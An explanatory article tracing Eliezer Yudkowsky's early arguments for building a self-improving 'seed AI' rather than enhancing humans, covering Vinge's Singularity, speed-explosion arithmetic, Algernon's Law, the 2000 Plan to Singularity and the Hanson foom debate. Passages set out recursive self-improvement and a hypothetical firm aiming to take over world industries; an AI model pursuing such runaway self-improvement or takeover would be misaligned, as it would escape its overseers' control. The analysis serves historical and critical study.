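# Yudkowsky and the early Singularity Institute on building AI rather than enhancing humans

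## What did Yudkowsky argue in 1996, and what was the choice between AI and enhanced humans?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence who helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000. In the decade after 1996, he came to argue that the first mind smarter than any human would be, and should be, a machine. The main alternative was to make people smarter.

De novo AI is artificial intelligence that programmers design from scratch, without copying or improving a human brain. Human enhancement, or intelligence amplification, means raising human intelligence with drugs, surgery, genetic changes or links between brain and computer. Uploading, which means scanning a human brain and running it as software, falls between the two because the mind keeps its human design but no longer runs on neurons.

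### Vinge's Singularity

The choice mattered because of an idea that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had popularized. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create minds of greater-than-human intelligence, an event he called the Singularity. He held that the old models of human affairs would stop working after it. Vinge argued that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run "what if" simulations in their heads instead of relying on trials in the world. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would speed up progress again, including by creating even more intelligent minds. Vinge took this idea of runaway progress from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had described a machine able to design better machines than itself.

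Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Computer interfaces might become so intimate that their users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. All but the biological route depend on better hardware. Because hardware was improving steadily, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

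Vinge noted that most people pictured only an AI project. He thought intelligence amplification through networks and interfaces was very likely easier, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He left open whether this approach was also safer.

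Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" would be a human-like mind that runs faster, while "strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind run at very high speed, which might never reach a human insight even after a thousand years of doggy life.

### "Staring into the Singularity"

Yudkowsky came across these ideas in a library copy of a Vinge collection. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he recalls his reaction: "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." Within months, aged seventeen and self-taught, he wrote to the Extropians, an email list for advocates of radical human improvement through technology. He was considering both machines and improved humans from the start. His message of 18 November 1996, *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), announced two web pages, the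 essay "Staring into the Singularity" and "Algernon's Law". The second was a practical guide to enhancing human intelligence with existing technology, despite the rule in its title, that any simple enhancement is a net evolutionary disadvantage.

Yudkowsky kept revising the essay, and most readers today know the 2001 version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*. A commenter on *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications*, a list on the forum LessWrong, could find no copy older than one updated in 2000. Some of the 1996 wording survives in emails that quote it.

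*Re: Singularity-worship* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a reply of 3 December to a sceptic on the list, gives the essay's definition of smartness, which covers what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. These depend on the mind's "semantic primitives", the ideas it handles as single units, and on the structures it can build from them. For example, a fluent reader takes in a whole word at a glance, while a child assembles it from letters. On this account, a smarter mind thinks in larger units, and speeding up a mind does not enlarge them.

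The essay calls a full step of this sort a Perceptual Transcend, in which the structures one generation had to build with effort become the primitives of the next. After one such step, a mind would perceive all human knowledge at once, as people now see a picture.

The sceptic had suggested that intelligence might level off at some universal point. Yudkowsky conceded that it was "an open question" whether a new layer of thought would appear on top of the new primitives, and that he had invented the concept in perhaps thirty seconds. But he argued that with enough computing power, engineers could turn any known structure into a primitive by brute force, and that this alone would put the result beyond human comprehension. His argument for a difference in kind therefore depended partly on having a great deal of hardware.

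If smarter minds differ in this way, nobody can say much about life among them. Yudkowsky had no patience with people who tried to do so by scaling up familiar quantities. When someone on the list imagined the irritations of an AI with an IQ of 1600, Yudkowsky (1996), in *SI*, answered with a clergyman's description of Heaven, whose walls were 396,000 times higher than the Great Wall of China. For evidence, he drew on his own experience. In an earlier message of 2 December, also titled *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) described a program that he had struggled with for days in a bad spell and fixed in about fifteen minutes in a good one. He wrote that if this difference were magnified a few hundred times, it would be futile to discuss problems that smarter minds will solve in seconds. The anecdote shows that one person's ability varies, but it does little to show that the future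 is unknowable. Yudkowsky did not hold to that conclusion himself, since he was confident that the "Powers", his word for the resulting superintelligences, would be ethical.

That confidence came from the essay's "interim meaning of life," which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Yudkowsky's reasoning, as he gave it in December, starts from how goals depend on one another. A person crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. A meaning of life would be a goal at the end of such a chain that justifies itself. Yudkowsky could not find one. He reasoned that a superintelligence might, so the sensible goal in the meantime was to create one, and that a mind able to question all its goals would then act on whatever it found. The argument depends on there being an objective answer and on that answer motivating whoever finds it. Anyone who accepts both assumptions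 has no reason to wait, or to prefer one route over another except for speed.

In 1996 Yudkowsky still put enhancing humans ahead of building AI. His message of 2 December lists what to concentrate on, in order: intelligence enhancement, nanotechnology, faster computers and, last, artificial intelligence. He doubted that an unenhanced human could design anything as complex as an AI architecture. He also thought that faster computers were no use to people who could not program them, and that nanotechnology by itself might destroy the Earth. Enhanced people could then handle the rest, and he thought enhancement was possible within two years if the work went well. Yudkowsky's (1996) *Extropian Form Letter*, a draft outline for newcomers from the same week, likewise attributes "runaway positive feedback" to intelligence amplification, although its first item is an argument about computers.

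### The speed argument

*Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, a blog post by Papworth (2005), quotes the opening of the revised essay. In it, Yudkowsky argues that computing speed doubles every two years, or more exactly, every two years of work. If computer programs do the work, he argues, speed doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the programs experience them.

Suppose, then, that AIs as capable as human engineers take over the design of computers. Their first doubling takes two years. They now run on machines twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and the waiting times add up to a finite total:

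2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Before the four years are out, speed passes every finite value. In general, a doubling time of T years gives a limit of 2T.

In an open letter in *Nanotechnology* ten days after the announcement, Yudkowsky (1996) used eighteen-month doublings to estimate that a runaway would come three years after computers matched the brain. He put the brain at 10^17 operations a second and the computers of the day at 10^12. Closing that 100,000-fold gap takes between sixteen and seventeen doublings, or about 25 years, and adding the three years gives roughly 2025. The revised essay gives 2021. Both years have passed without a runaway of this kind.

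The feedback loop works only for a mind that runs on the hardware it is improving. A drug or a gene might make an engineer cleverer, and a cleverer engineer might finish the next chip sooner. But the new chip doesn't speed up the engineer's neurons, so the one after it takes just as long to design. An engineer made of software, whether an AI or an uploaded human, would run faster on each new chip and design the next one sooner. The argument therefore favours software minds over biological ones, but it doesn't settle whether programmers should write such a mind from scratch or copy one from a human brain.

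Nor was the argument new. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the whole subject, names it the "speed explosion" and traces it to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had put it into equations that bring out what the short version hides. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

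dc/dt = R x and d(ln x)/dt = A c.

Spending adds researchers faster as computing gets cheaper, and computing gets cheaper faster as researchers multiply. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that the original community alone would double x every four years. Together the two equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because growth rises with the square of c, the community reaches infinite size in a finite time for any positive R. The time depends on spending. If a year's spending at starting prices buys the equivalent of the whole human community, it takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half. If R is zero, c stays at 1 and there is no explosion. Yudkowsky's version has no term for spending.

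Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are ceasing to hold. The weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. So far, that had required a radically new technology each time, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He instead estimated that the scientific community would become about a hundred times more capable within the 11 years.

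Chalmers agrees that physics rules out a literal infinity, but he thinks human thought is probably far from the physical limits, which leaves room for a very large increase. His more damaging objection is that a speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion, and the reverse. The argument also starts only once AIs match human engineers. Chalmers thought the main obstacle to that was finding the right algorithms, in which case hardware trends would be little help in predicting when it will happen. He notes that by 2010 Yudkowsky had marked the essay obsolete and no longer endorsed the estimate or the argument from hardware trends.

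Another difficulty is that designing chips takes more than thought. Companies must build factories, run test batches and raise money, and none of this goes faster because the designers think faster. Suppose such work takes six months of each two-year cycle. The thinking time shrinks from eighteen months to nine, then four and a half, but the cycle never drops below six months, so the cycles no longer add up to a finite total. Ten years would still bring about fourteen doublings, a factor of about 16,000, compared with five doublings and a factor of 32 at the old pace. Fixed delays therefore remove the four-year limit, but progress still accelerates, provided that the delays stay fixed and the design problems do not get harder.

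Yudkowsky himself later offered evidence for this side. In his essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the past or ten years in the future. He guessed "not all that much": a doubling time of nineteen months with the older computers, or seventeen with the newer ones, instead of eighteen. The example is not a direct refutation, because a faster computer doesn't make its user think faster. But it shows that by then he attributed little of the pace of chip-making to computing power.

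He had never relied heavily on the infinity. In his open letter of November 1996, he called his own arguments "totally implausible". He thought they were too optimistic, because bacteria that keep doubling in a dish never come to outweigh the Earth, and too pessimistic, because bacteria, unlike researchers, cannot think. When the economist Robin Hanson quoted the passage on the list two years later, Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, replied that it illustrated positive feedback and was not a technical argument. He said nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He defended it as a "least-case argument" that once AIs, uploads or enhanced specialists can affect the rate of progress, the human record is no longer a guide to that rate. This claim is far weaker than the four-year sum, and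 it gives machines no special advantage over enhanced people.

His priorities had changed since 1996, when he doubted that an unenhanced human could design an AI. In the same reply, written in September 1998, he said that with computing power equal to a human brain and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project" he could have a superhuman AI running within five years.

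## Why did he expect enhanced humans to come too late?

In 1996 Yudkowsky ranked intelligence enhancement first among the things to work on. By January 2000 he had a plan for building an AI and kept enhancement as a backup. He thought that improving a brain nearly always has a drawback, and that an enhancement project could not finish before a more dangerous technology arrived.

### Algernon's Law

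The biological argument comes from the second of the two web pages he announced in November 1996. *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996; revised 1999) states: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Algernon is a laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which surgery temporarily makes first the mouse and then a man far more intelligent.

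The reasoning starts from the recent and rapid growth of the human brain. Most of the brain's methods of thinking are probably new in evolutionary terms, so they should not yet depend on one another so tightly that further change is difficult. A single mutation that made people much cleverer without any drawback should therefore have appeared and spread already, but none has. Any simple change that greatly increases intelligence must then have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits, as measured in surviving descendants.

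*Nootropics and Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1997), an email to the Extropians list, describes what the drawback might be. Cleverer people might leave fewer children, because their neighbours turn on them or they lose interest in reproduction. The change might run into a physical limit, such as the width of the birth canal or the energy that neurons consume. Or improving one mental ability might weaken another, which Yudkowsky considered the main point of the law.

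He illustrated this with some arithmetic. Suppose an ability works by searching a tree of possibilities d steps ahead, with b choices at each step. Searching the whole tree takes about b^d neurons, if each possibility needs one. With two choices at each step, 1,000 neurons are enough to search ten steps ahead and 2,000 are enough for eleven, so doubling the neurons adds only 10% more depth. With four choices at each step, a million neurons are enough for ten steps. Taking all of another ability's million neurons would add only half a step, and that other ability would be lost. Yudkowsky offered the search tree only "for the sake of discussion", and he gave no evidence that mental abilities work like this.

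He also called the law "a tool, not a message of despair", and he described several ways around it. Unlike evolution, human designers can plan ahead, so they could combine changes that are each harmful alone but compensate for one another. Natural selection would probably discard the first change before the others arrived. A change may also be bad for a person's genes without harming the person. Neurons that ran twice as fast but burned eight times the energy would have been ruinous for a prehistoric hunter, but Yudkowsky thought modern medicine could probably cope with them.

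His favourite exception was the "Specialist", a person with one ability raised far above the normal range while others were weakened. He believed that an ability kept unusually active, especially in childhood, would take over neurons from neighbouring abilities, and that particular emotions trigger particular abilities. Changing someone's emotions might therefore favour one kind of thinking. Specialists would have fared badly in the ancestral environment, but if they could solve problems that nobody else could, humanity could solve more.

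The search-tree arithmetic counts against this idea. If all the neurons of one ability add only half a step to another, a Specialist loses a great deal and gains very little. The proposal works only if some abilities benefit from extra neurons far more than those in Yudkowsky's example, and his main evidence that such abilities exist was himself. He believed he was a natural Specialist, strong at analysing causes and designing complex systems but short of mental energy and everyday planning ability. A gifted child with ordinary weaknesses would fit the same description. He cited his score of 1410 on the SAT, the American college entrance test, at age eleven, but later called the statistics behind it "basically useless" because he had skipped a grade. He also admitted that he had put most of the other signs into words only after he had the theory.

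The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg later gave the underlying idea a more careful form. Sandberg had taken part in the 1997 discussion, where he doubted that any drug could improve thinking without side effects. Bostrom and Sandberg, in *The Wisdom of Nature*, offered a rule of thumb for judging proposed enhancements, and Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, brought it up to date. Anyone who proposes an enhancement should first explain why humans have not already evolved it. Bostrom and colleagues accept three kinds of answer:

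- **The trade-off has changed.** The brain is 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, which mattered far more when food was scarce. Caesarean births have also loosened the limit on the size of a baby's head.
- **Evolution could not make the change.** It may have lacked a tool or material that people now have.
- **People want something different.** Evolution favours reproduction, and people value other things as well.

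Yudkowsky had given versions of all three. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a better capacity for abstract symbols might be worth a somewhat worse sense of smell or direction, which is a mild form of Specialization. They are more cautious where nobody understands the trade-off, as with drugs that reduce the need for sleep, because sleep does more than save energy. In practice, unlike with Algernon's Law, their question has to be answered separately for each enhancement, and the answer is sometimes encouraging.

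*Subject X17′s Surgery*, a critique on LessWrong, identifies a gap in the original reasoning. A change that is easy for a surgeon may be impossible for a mutation. A surgeon could implant a material that the body cannot make, or fit an operation to the shape of one adult's brain, so the lack of a natural mutation is little evidence that such procedures would fail. The same discussion quotes a later comment in which Yudkowsky attributed the law to "an even stranger phase" of his "wild and reckless youth". He was disowning the formulation, but he still believed that brains are hard to upgrade.

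Even if the law is right, it only rules out easy gains that have no drawbacks, and Yudkowsky was willing to accept drawbacks. So the law doesn't imply that enhanced humans would come late. He concluded that they would come too late by comparing dates.

### "The Plan to Singularity"

On New Year's Day 2000, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that his strategy for reaching the Singularity was open to the public, with a target date of 2010 (Yudkowsky, 2000, *SITE*). *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) centres on a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can repeatedly redesign itself. Volunteers would write the core software and give it away. Businesses would use it to make programming cheaper, and their profits would attract more programmers and computing power. He hoped for the kind of growth that had built the Web, and he thought that about $100,000 would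 be enough to get started.

To decide which technologies mattered, he gave each one a "CRNS" date, short for "Current Rate No Singularity". This is the year the technology would arrive at the current pace, without special effort or help from the other technologies on the list. For example, the date for uploading assumes that nobody has nanotechnology, which in these texts means machines that build things atom by atom. The dates below are from the April 2001 version.

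| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010, or earlier |
| Adults re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| Headbands linking brain and computer | 2020 |
| AI | 2020 |
| People modified as children begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading for everyone | 2060 |

Of his dates, the one for nanotechnology had the most support. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the idea, had predicted 2015 in a magazine article. Yudkowsky turned this into a range, with a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020 and a 50% chance by 2012. After reports of breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the 50% date to 2010 or earlier. As recently as July 1999, he had been using 2015.

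Yudkowsky called the dates "best guesses", and he could not give a source for at least one of them. In August 1999 a member of the list who wrote as den Otter looked up the article by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle that Yudkowsky had cited for uploading in 2040, and found no such estimate in it. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, conceded this and said he could not find the right source, but he kept the date in the plan.

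### The nanotechnology deadline

The dates mattered because Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to end in a war that might kill everyone. In *Major Technologies* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he had predicted "a major storm" within fifteen years unless somebody achieved a "quick kill" in AI. In August he sketched how it might begin. If a nanotechnology company such as Zyvex succeeded, the US government would probably confiscate the invention. It would then conquer the world or try to keep the secret, and if the secret got out, a rival might launch a pre-emptive nuclear attack. In the plan he argued that nanotechnological weapons lack the built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely, but he admitted that he found it hard to picture the stages leading to a nanotechnological war.

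Den Otter reasonably asked why, if nanotechnology was so powerful, uploading would take another 25 years after it arrived. Yudkowsky agreed that it wouldn't and estimated four years, but he expected military weapons within three months and thought there would never be a defence against them. In the plan, he similarly argued that medical devices that work safely inside a human body are harder to build than weapons that work in the open air, so the weapons would probably come first. Whatever year nanotechnology arrives, the argument requires only that it make killing people easier before it makes improving them easier.

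Some kind of Singularity therefore had to come before nanotechnology. Yudkowsky set the target for AI at 2005 to 2010, at least ten years ahead of its CRNS date. Uploading would have had to arrive thirty years early, which he called "basically impossible".

But he expected adults re-engineered for rationality five years before AI, and headbands in the same year as AI, so the dates in his table alone give no reason to prefer AI to these two enhancements. He preferred AI because he thought it was "easy" to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate.

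In his emails from the summer of 1999, Yudkowsky compared the practical obstacles to enhancement and AI. In *IA projects (was IA vs. AI)* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he called enhancement "probably the single easiest Singularity project to run, in strictly technological terms". He thought it would cost a few million dollars if the people running it were willing to "take casualties". But he expected it to be thoroughly illegal, and running it in secret or in a poor country would add to the cost. An enhancement project would need a hospital, brain scanners and a laboratory. He thought an AI project might need only ordinary home computers linked over the internet, and encryption could hide what the programmers were doing.

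So he thought enhancement would come late mainly because of law and logistics. The claim that it was technically easy was doubtful, since the "working sample" he offered to a future project was himself. The legal obstacle was also more than red tape, since the project would have performed experimental brain surgery on healthy people, including children, and expected some of them to come to harm. Modified children would also have needed years to grow up, however much money the project had.

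### Was the hurry worth the risk?

Hurrying to build an AI was worthwhile only if the AI was less dangerous than the war, and Yudkowsky was no longer confident that it was. In July 1999, he put the chance that superintelligent machines would be benevolent at 50%.

The plan gives a formula for comparing actions: multiply the probability of each outcome by its value and add up the results. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never done the arithmetic, because getting the relative sizes roughly right was enough to give clear advice. In one of his examples, a first action leads to the Singularity with probability 50% and to nanotechnological war with probability 30%. For a second action, the probabilities are 45% and 20%. If the Singularity is worth 1 and the war is worth −L, the first action is worth 0.5 − 0.3L and the second 0.45 − 0.2L. The second is therefore better whenever L is greater than 0.5,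 so someone who thinks the war would be more than half as bad as the Singularity would be good should accept a lower chance of success to make war less likely.

This reasoning counted against enhancement, which Yudkowsky thought would be slow. He told den Otter that it involved so many preconditions that its results would have to be hugely better to make up for the added risk of war. If anything, he expected them to be worse. He thought human minds were "messy" and not built to survive changes to their basic design, so an enhanced person was far more likely than an AI to go destructively insane. He said he would trust an AI before he trusted himself.

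The argument also relied on his assumption, stated only in passing, that the odds of a benevolent superintelligence were "absolute", meaning that nobody could do much to change them. If so, waiting gains nothing and leaves more time for a war. But if careful work can improve the odds, the benefit of each year of preparation must be weighed against that year's added risk of war.

### If nanotechnology came first

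Yudkowsky planned for losing the race. His first priority was to keep some people alive, probably in stations in space. His second was a "brute-force" seed AI, designed in advance to make up for its lack of intelligence with the enormous speed of computers built by nanotechnology. He considered this the most effective single preparation.

If that failed too, the next fallback was "emergency neurotranscendence", an attempt to increase the raw power of a human brain by every means available, probably with tiny devices attached to its neurons. The enhanced person was supposed to write the brute-force AI, or at least save humanity from the consequences of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky expected the necessary medicine to arrive later than the weapons, so he thought the project would have to rely on designs made in advance, the goodwill of whoever controlled the technology, or cutting corners on safety.

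He also liked the much gentler idea of letting people watch their own brain activity on a scanner and learn to notice when they were rationalizing. He called these people Zetetics and hoped they would be hard to corrupt. He saw only a "fringe" probability that a government would hand them control of nanotechnology.

### The forecasts in 2026

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology deadline was wrong. His 95% range ended in 2020, and nobody has built a general-purpose machine of the kind Drexler described or fought a war over one. This forecast was the one that made every slower route look hopeless. As far as nanotechnology was concerned, there was time to attempt enhancement.

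Nobody met the target for AI either. There was no self-improving AI of human ability by 2010, and no superhuman one by 2020. AI has since advanced very quickly, and by 2026 it was doing work that had recently required human experts. The plan was more accurate about economics than about dates, because companies could sell each improvement in AI as they made it, and the sales helped attract money for the next.

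Enhancement has fallen further behind. No treatment re-engineers adults for rationality, though the CRNS date for this passed eleven years ago. Brain implants have let some paralysed people control computers, but this restores a lost ability and does not make them superhumanly intelligent. Some companies offer to rank embryos by predicted intelligence, but choosing among a couple's embryos is a far smaller step than redesigning a brain. Children born from such a choice today will not be adults until the 2040s, and anyone modified as a child would already have to be growing up to contribute by 2030. The date for uploading is still fourteen years away.

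Yudkowsky expected supporters of human enhancement to lack money, and they are still looking for it. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an essay posted in 2024, appeals to wealthy donors to fund existing projects and start new ones, and asks experts in stem cells, reproductive biology and brain-computer interfaces to join them. It compares the methods in a table of numbers that the author repeatedly says are made up.

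## Why would self-improvement favour machines over improved brains?

Yudkowsky also had an argument against enhancement that did not depend on a deadline. In September 1998 Hal Finney, another member of the Extropians list, pointed out that people in one of Vinge's novels seem to reach the Singularity by linking their minds, without any advanced AI. Yudkowsky replied that this made for good stories but that he expected the real Singularity to come from AI. A few Specialists might write the last lines of the AI's code, he wrote, "but we will not actually be the Singularity." He called enhancement "a two-stage cycle" in which people improve a technology that then improves people. An AI that can rewrite itself needs only one step. He also said that his own methods of enhancement took years and had to begin in infancy to be truly effective.

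Even if each round of improvement raised ability equally in people and in software, software could improve much faster because its rounds could be shorter. Suppose, for illustration, that every round raises ability by 10%. A round in people might take 20 years, because modified children must grow up before they can design the next change. If a round in software takes six months, software goes through 40 rounds in those 20 years, and its ability rises about 45-fold (1.1^40), while human ability rises by 10%. The example assumes that every software round keeps yielding 10%, which critics dispute.

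### Advantages of a designed mind

Yudkowsky (2002) developed the idea at length in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which appeared in print in 2007 as a chapter in a collection on general AI. Most of the text is a theory of how the human mind works. The third part returns to the seed AI of his earlier plan, which he now defined as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". In recursive self-improvement, each gain in intelligence helps to produce the next.

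He began with the point from *Algernon's Law* that evolution, unlike a human designer, cannot plan several changes together. The genetic code has 64 three-letter codons for just 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Giving a spare codon a new meaning would make new proteins possible, but it would corrupt every gene that already uses that codon unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. Deliberate thought also arrived last in human evolution, so the older parts of the brain have had little time to adapt to it. The parts of a seed AI would develop together, and the AI would use whatever intelligence it had so far to help improve them.

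Yudkowsky acknowledged that the brain had several advantages over AI. Humans were generally intelligent, unlike the AIs of 2002, and were also "proven software". He thought the brain had far more raw computing power than any supercomputer of the time, and that neurons had built-in support for recognizing patterns that might take a great deal of computing power to simulate. Evolution had probably refined the brain's simpler parts more thoroughly than any team of programmers could.

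But he also listed several advantages that a designed mind might have over a brain. One is a sense for code. People see faces and objects at a glance but have to reason their way through a program, and he compared a human programmer to a blind painter working one pixel at a time. An AI that perceived code directly might beat people at programming before it matched them at anything else. It might also observe its own workings, whereas people can think about their thoughts but cannot watch themselves form a memory or change how they do it. An AI could also be free of drives that suited prehistoric hunters but no longer suit anybody. He wrote that people with the same freedom would "use a volume control on 'boredom' at tax time".

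AIs might also share memories and skills directly, or merge into one bigger mind. People work in groups because nobody can build a bigger human, but Yudkowsky thought one big mind would often do better than a group. He argued that six humans have only a fair advantage over one human, while one human has an enormous advantage over six chimpanzees.

A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a chip of the period could take perhaps two billion steps a second, which makes it ten million times faster at doing one thing after another. But a brain has about 10^14 synapses working in parallel. If each passed 200 signals a second, and each signal counted as one operation, the brain would perform 2 × 10^16 operations a second. The chip would then need almost four months to imitate one second of brain activity. Yudkowsky therefore claimed that machines would have a speed advantage mainly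 in simple, routine thought, and added that with enough hardware an AI's whole mind might run faster than a human's.

Hardware was also something an AI could add. Since the time of *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor, brain size relative to the body had tripled. The prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports planning, had doubled again relative to the rest. That is a sixfold increase in about five million years. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a sixfold increase takes

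log₂(6) × 1.5 ≈ 2.58 × 1.5 ≈ 3.9 years.

The calculation is correct, but it compares brain tissue with computing power, and neither is a measure of intelligence. Computers had gone through many sixfold increases by 2002 without becoming generally intelligent, because nobody knew what software to run on them. Yudkowsky granted that intelligence is more a matter of software than hardware. The comparison also takes its rate of brain improvement from unguided evolution, and a geneticist who set out to enlarge the prefrontal cortex would not need five million years.

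### Weak and strong self-improvement

In the chapter's main argument, which doesn't depend on hardware, Yudkowsky divided any process of improvement into an improver and a "content base", the material that the improver works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the content grows and makes further content easier to add, but the improver stays about as intelligent as before. His main example is human culture, which has grown faster and faster because knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge, while the brains that produce it have hardly changed in fifty thousand years. He put evolution in the same class because natural selection did not become more intelligent as it produced more intelligent animals.

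In a strongly self-improving process, the improver becomes more intelligent as it improves the material it works on. A seed AI would be the first known example, because that material includes its own program. If this is right, nobody can predict its progress by extrapolating from human history. Its progress might be slower than cultural progress at first, while the AI is weak, and much faster later.

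Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a row of dominoes. The size of any one improvement matters less than whether it makes a second possible, and the second a third. He admitted that "we have no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement is ...".

Yudkowsky was more confident that AI would not settle at the human level. He argued that humans are the first species on Earth clever enough to ask about their own intelligence, so they should expect to be just past the minimum needed for asking. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a limit on intelligence lay just there, and a greater one if the same limit applied both to evolution working on neurons and to programmers working on transistors. The argument is good evidence against a hard ceiling at the human level, but weaker evidence about speed, because progress could continue past that level and still become slow and expensive.

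Yudkowsky did not think that any of this made the first general intelligence easier to build. Self-improvement would follow once a seed AI existed, he wrote, but it was "not a cheap way to achieve AI". He described four stages in the division of labour:

1. The AI does no more than an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do.
2. It improves a handful of its own parts, but too little to speed up the project.
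3. It takes over a significant part of the work, while nearly all the creativity still comes from the programmers.
4. It makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are still better at it or have more time to work.

The AI's contribution would equal and then exceed theirs only after these stages. The account depended on people being able to solve the problem of general intelligence in the first place.

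### Could enhanced people improve themselves strongly?

The chapter compares AI with unenhanced people. But if scientists redesigned human brains, and the people with those brains then designed better ones, the designers would be getting more intelligent. By Yudkowsky's own definition, that process would be strongly self-improving.

Yudkowsky came close to this problem in 2006, when Eric Baum, the author of *What is Thought?*, told him that he saw no real distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. Baum argued that people have invented new ways of thinking, such as the axiomatic method in mathematics, which improve intelligence itself and pass from person to person through language. Yudkowsky held to the distinction, although he no longer called the growth of culture exponential, and now said only that it should be possible to build some minds that improve strongly. He challenged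 Baum to "try thinking your neurons into running at 200MHz instead of 200Hz." His principle was "The further down you reach, the more power." He argued that advice such as "try to falsify your theories" pulls a few levers on an enormous machine that people did not build, and that the same words carved on a rock do nothing.

This is a fair answer to Baum, because culture doesn't change neurons, but it doesn't address proposals to change them through genes or surgery. Those methods act at a lower level than advice does, so by Yudkowsky's principle they should be more powerful.

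Two practical differences remain: time, as in the two-stage cycle, and access. A programmer can copy an AI, change the copy, test it and delete it if it is worse, with a thousand copies at once. A surgeon, by contrast, has one patient, who must consent and may not recover from a mistake. Brains also have biological limits that software does not, since no known treatment would make neurons fire a million times faster. These are strong reasons to expect machines to improve faster, but they are differences of degree, which the contrast between weak and strong self-improvement had made look like a difference in kind.

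### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that even machines would undergo runaway self-improvement. He and Yudkowsky debated this in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI suddenly becoming far more capable by improving itself.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to use a set of tools to improve one another and keep the results to itself until it can take over most of the world's industries. Investors would want to know why this should work, since tools have always helped to make better tools, and Hanson counted no more than three times in human history when such mutual improvement substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

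The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it then lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed some key insight, but argued that most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single one, could do without that community.

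Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop had been too weak. *Sustained Strong Recursion* gives the example of a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a bond that pays $500 a year and spends the interest. His income rises to $100,500 a year and stays there. If he instead put $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, his holding would grow by 4% a year and reach about $711,000 after fifty years. Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips," Yudkowsky wrote, so better computers made his team only a little better at improving computers, and the gains stopped there.

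Hanson replied that a loop in which each improvement encourages the next doesn't necessarily speed up, so it was an open question which AIs would speed up. He also found the model "extremely stark" because it left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. Yudkowsky agreed that most AIs would not take off and that a self-improving process could stall for a very long time.

Engelbart was trying to enhance human intelligence, and titled his 1962 paper "Augmenting Human Intellect". His failure therefore fits Yudkowsky's view that enhancement through technology feeds back too slowly, and is weaker evidence about a mind that can change itself. Much of Hanson's case was also about whether one small team could get ahead of everyone else, but machines could improve faster than people even if the improvements came from a whole industry, as they since have.

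### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the dispute as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a mind gets back when it uses an improvement to look for further improvements. He borrowed the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor gives rise to.

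Suppose that an improvement of size 1 leads to further improvements of size k, those lead to more of size k², and so on. The total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

If k is less than 1, the total improvement levels off at 1/(1 − k) times the first improvement, which is twice the first improvement when k = 0.5 and ten times when k = 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The domino analogy from 2002 describes the same process.

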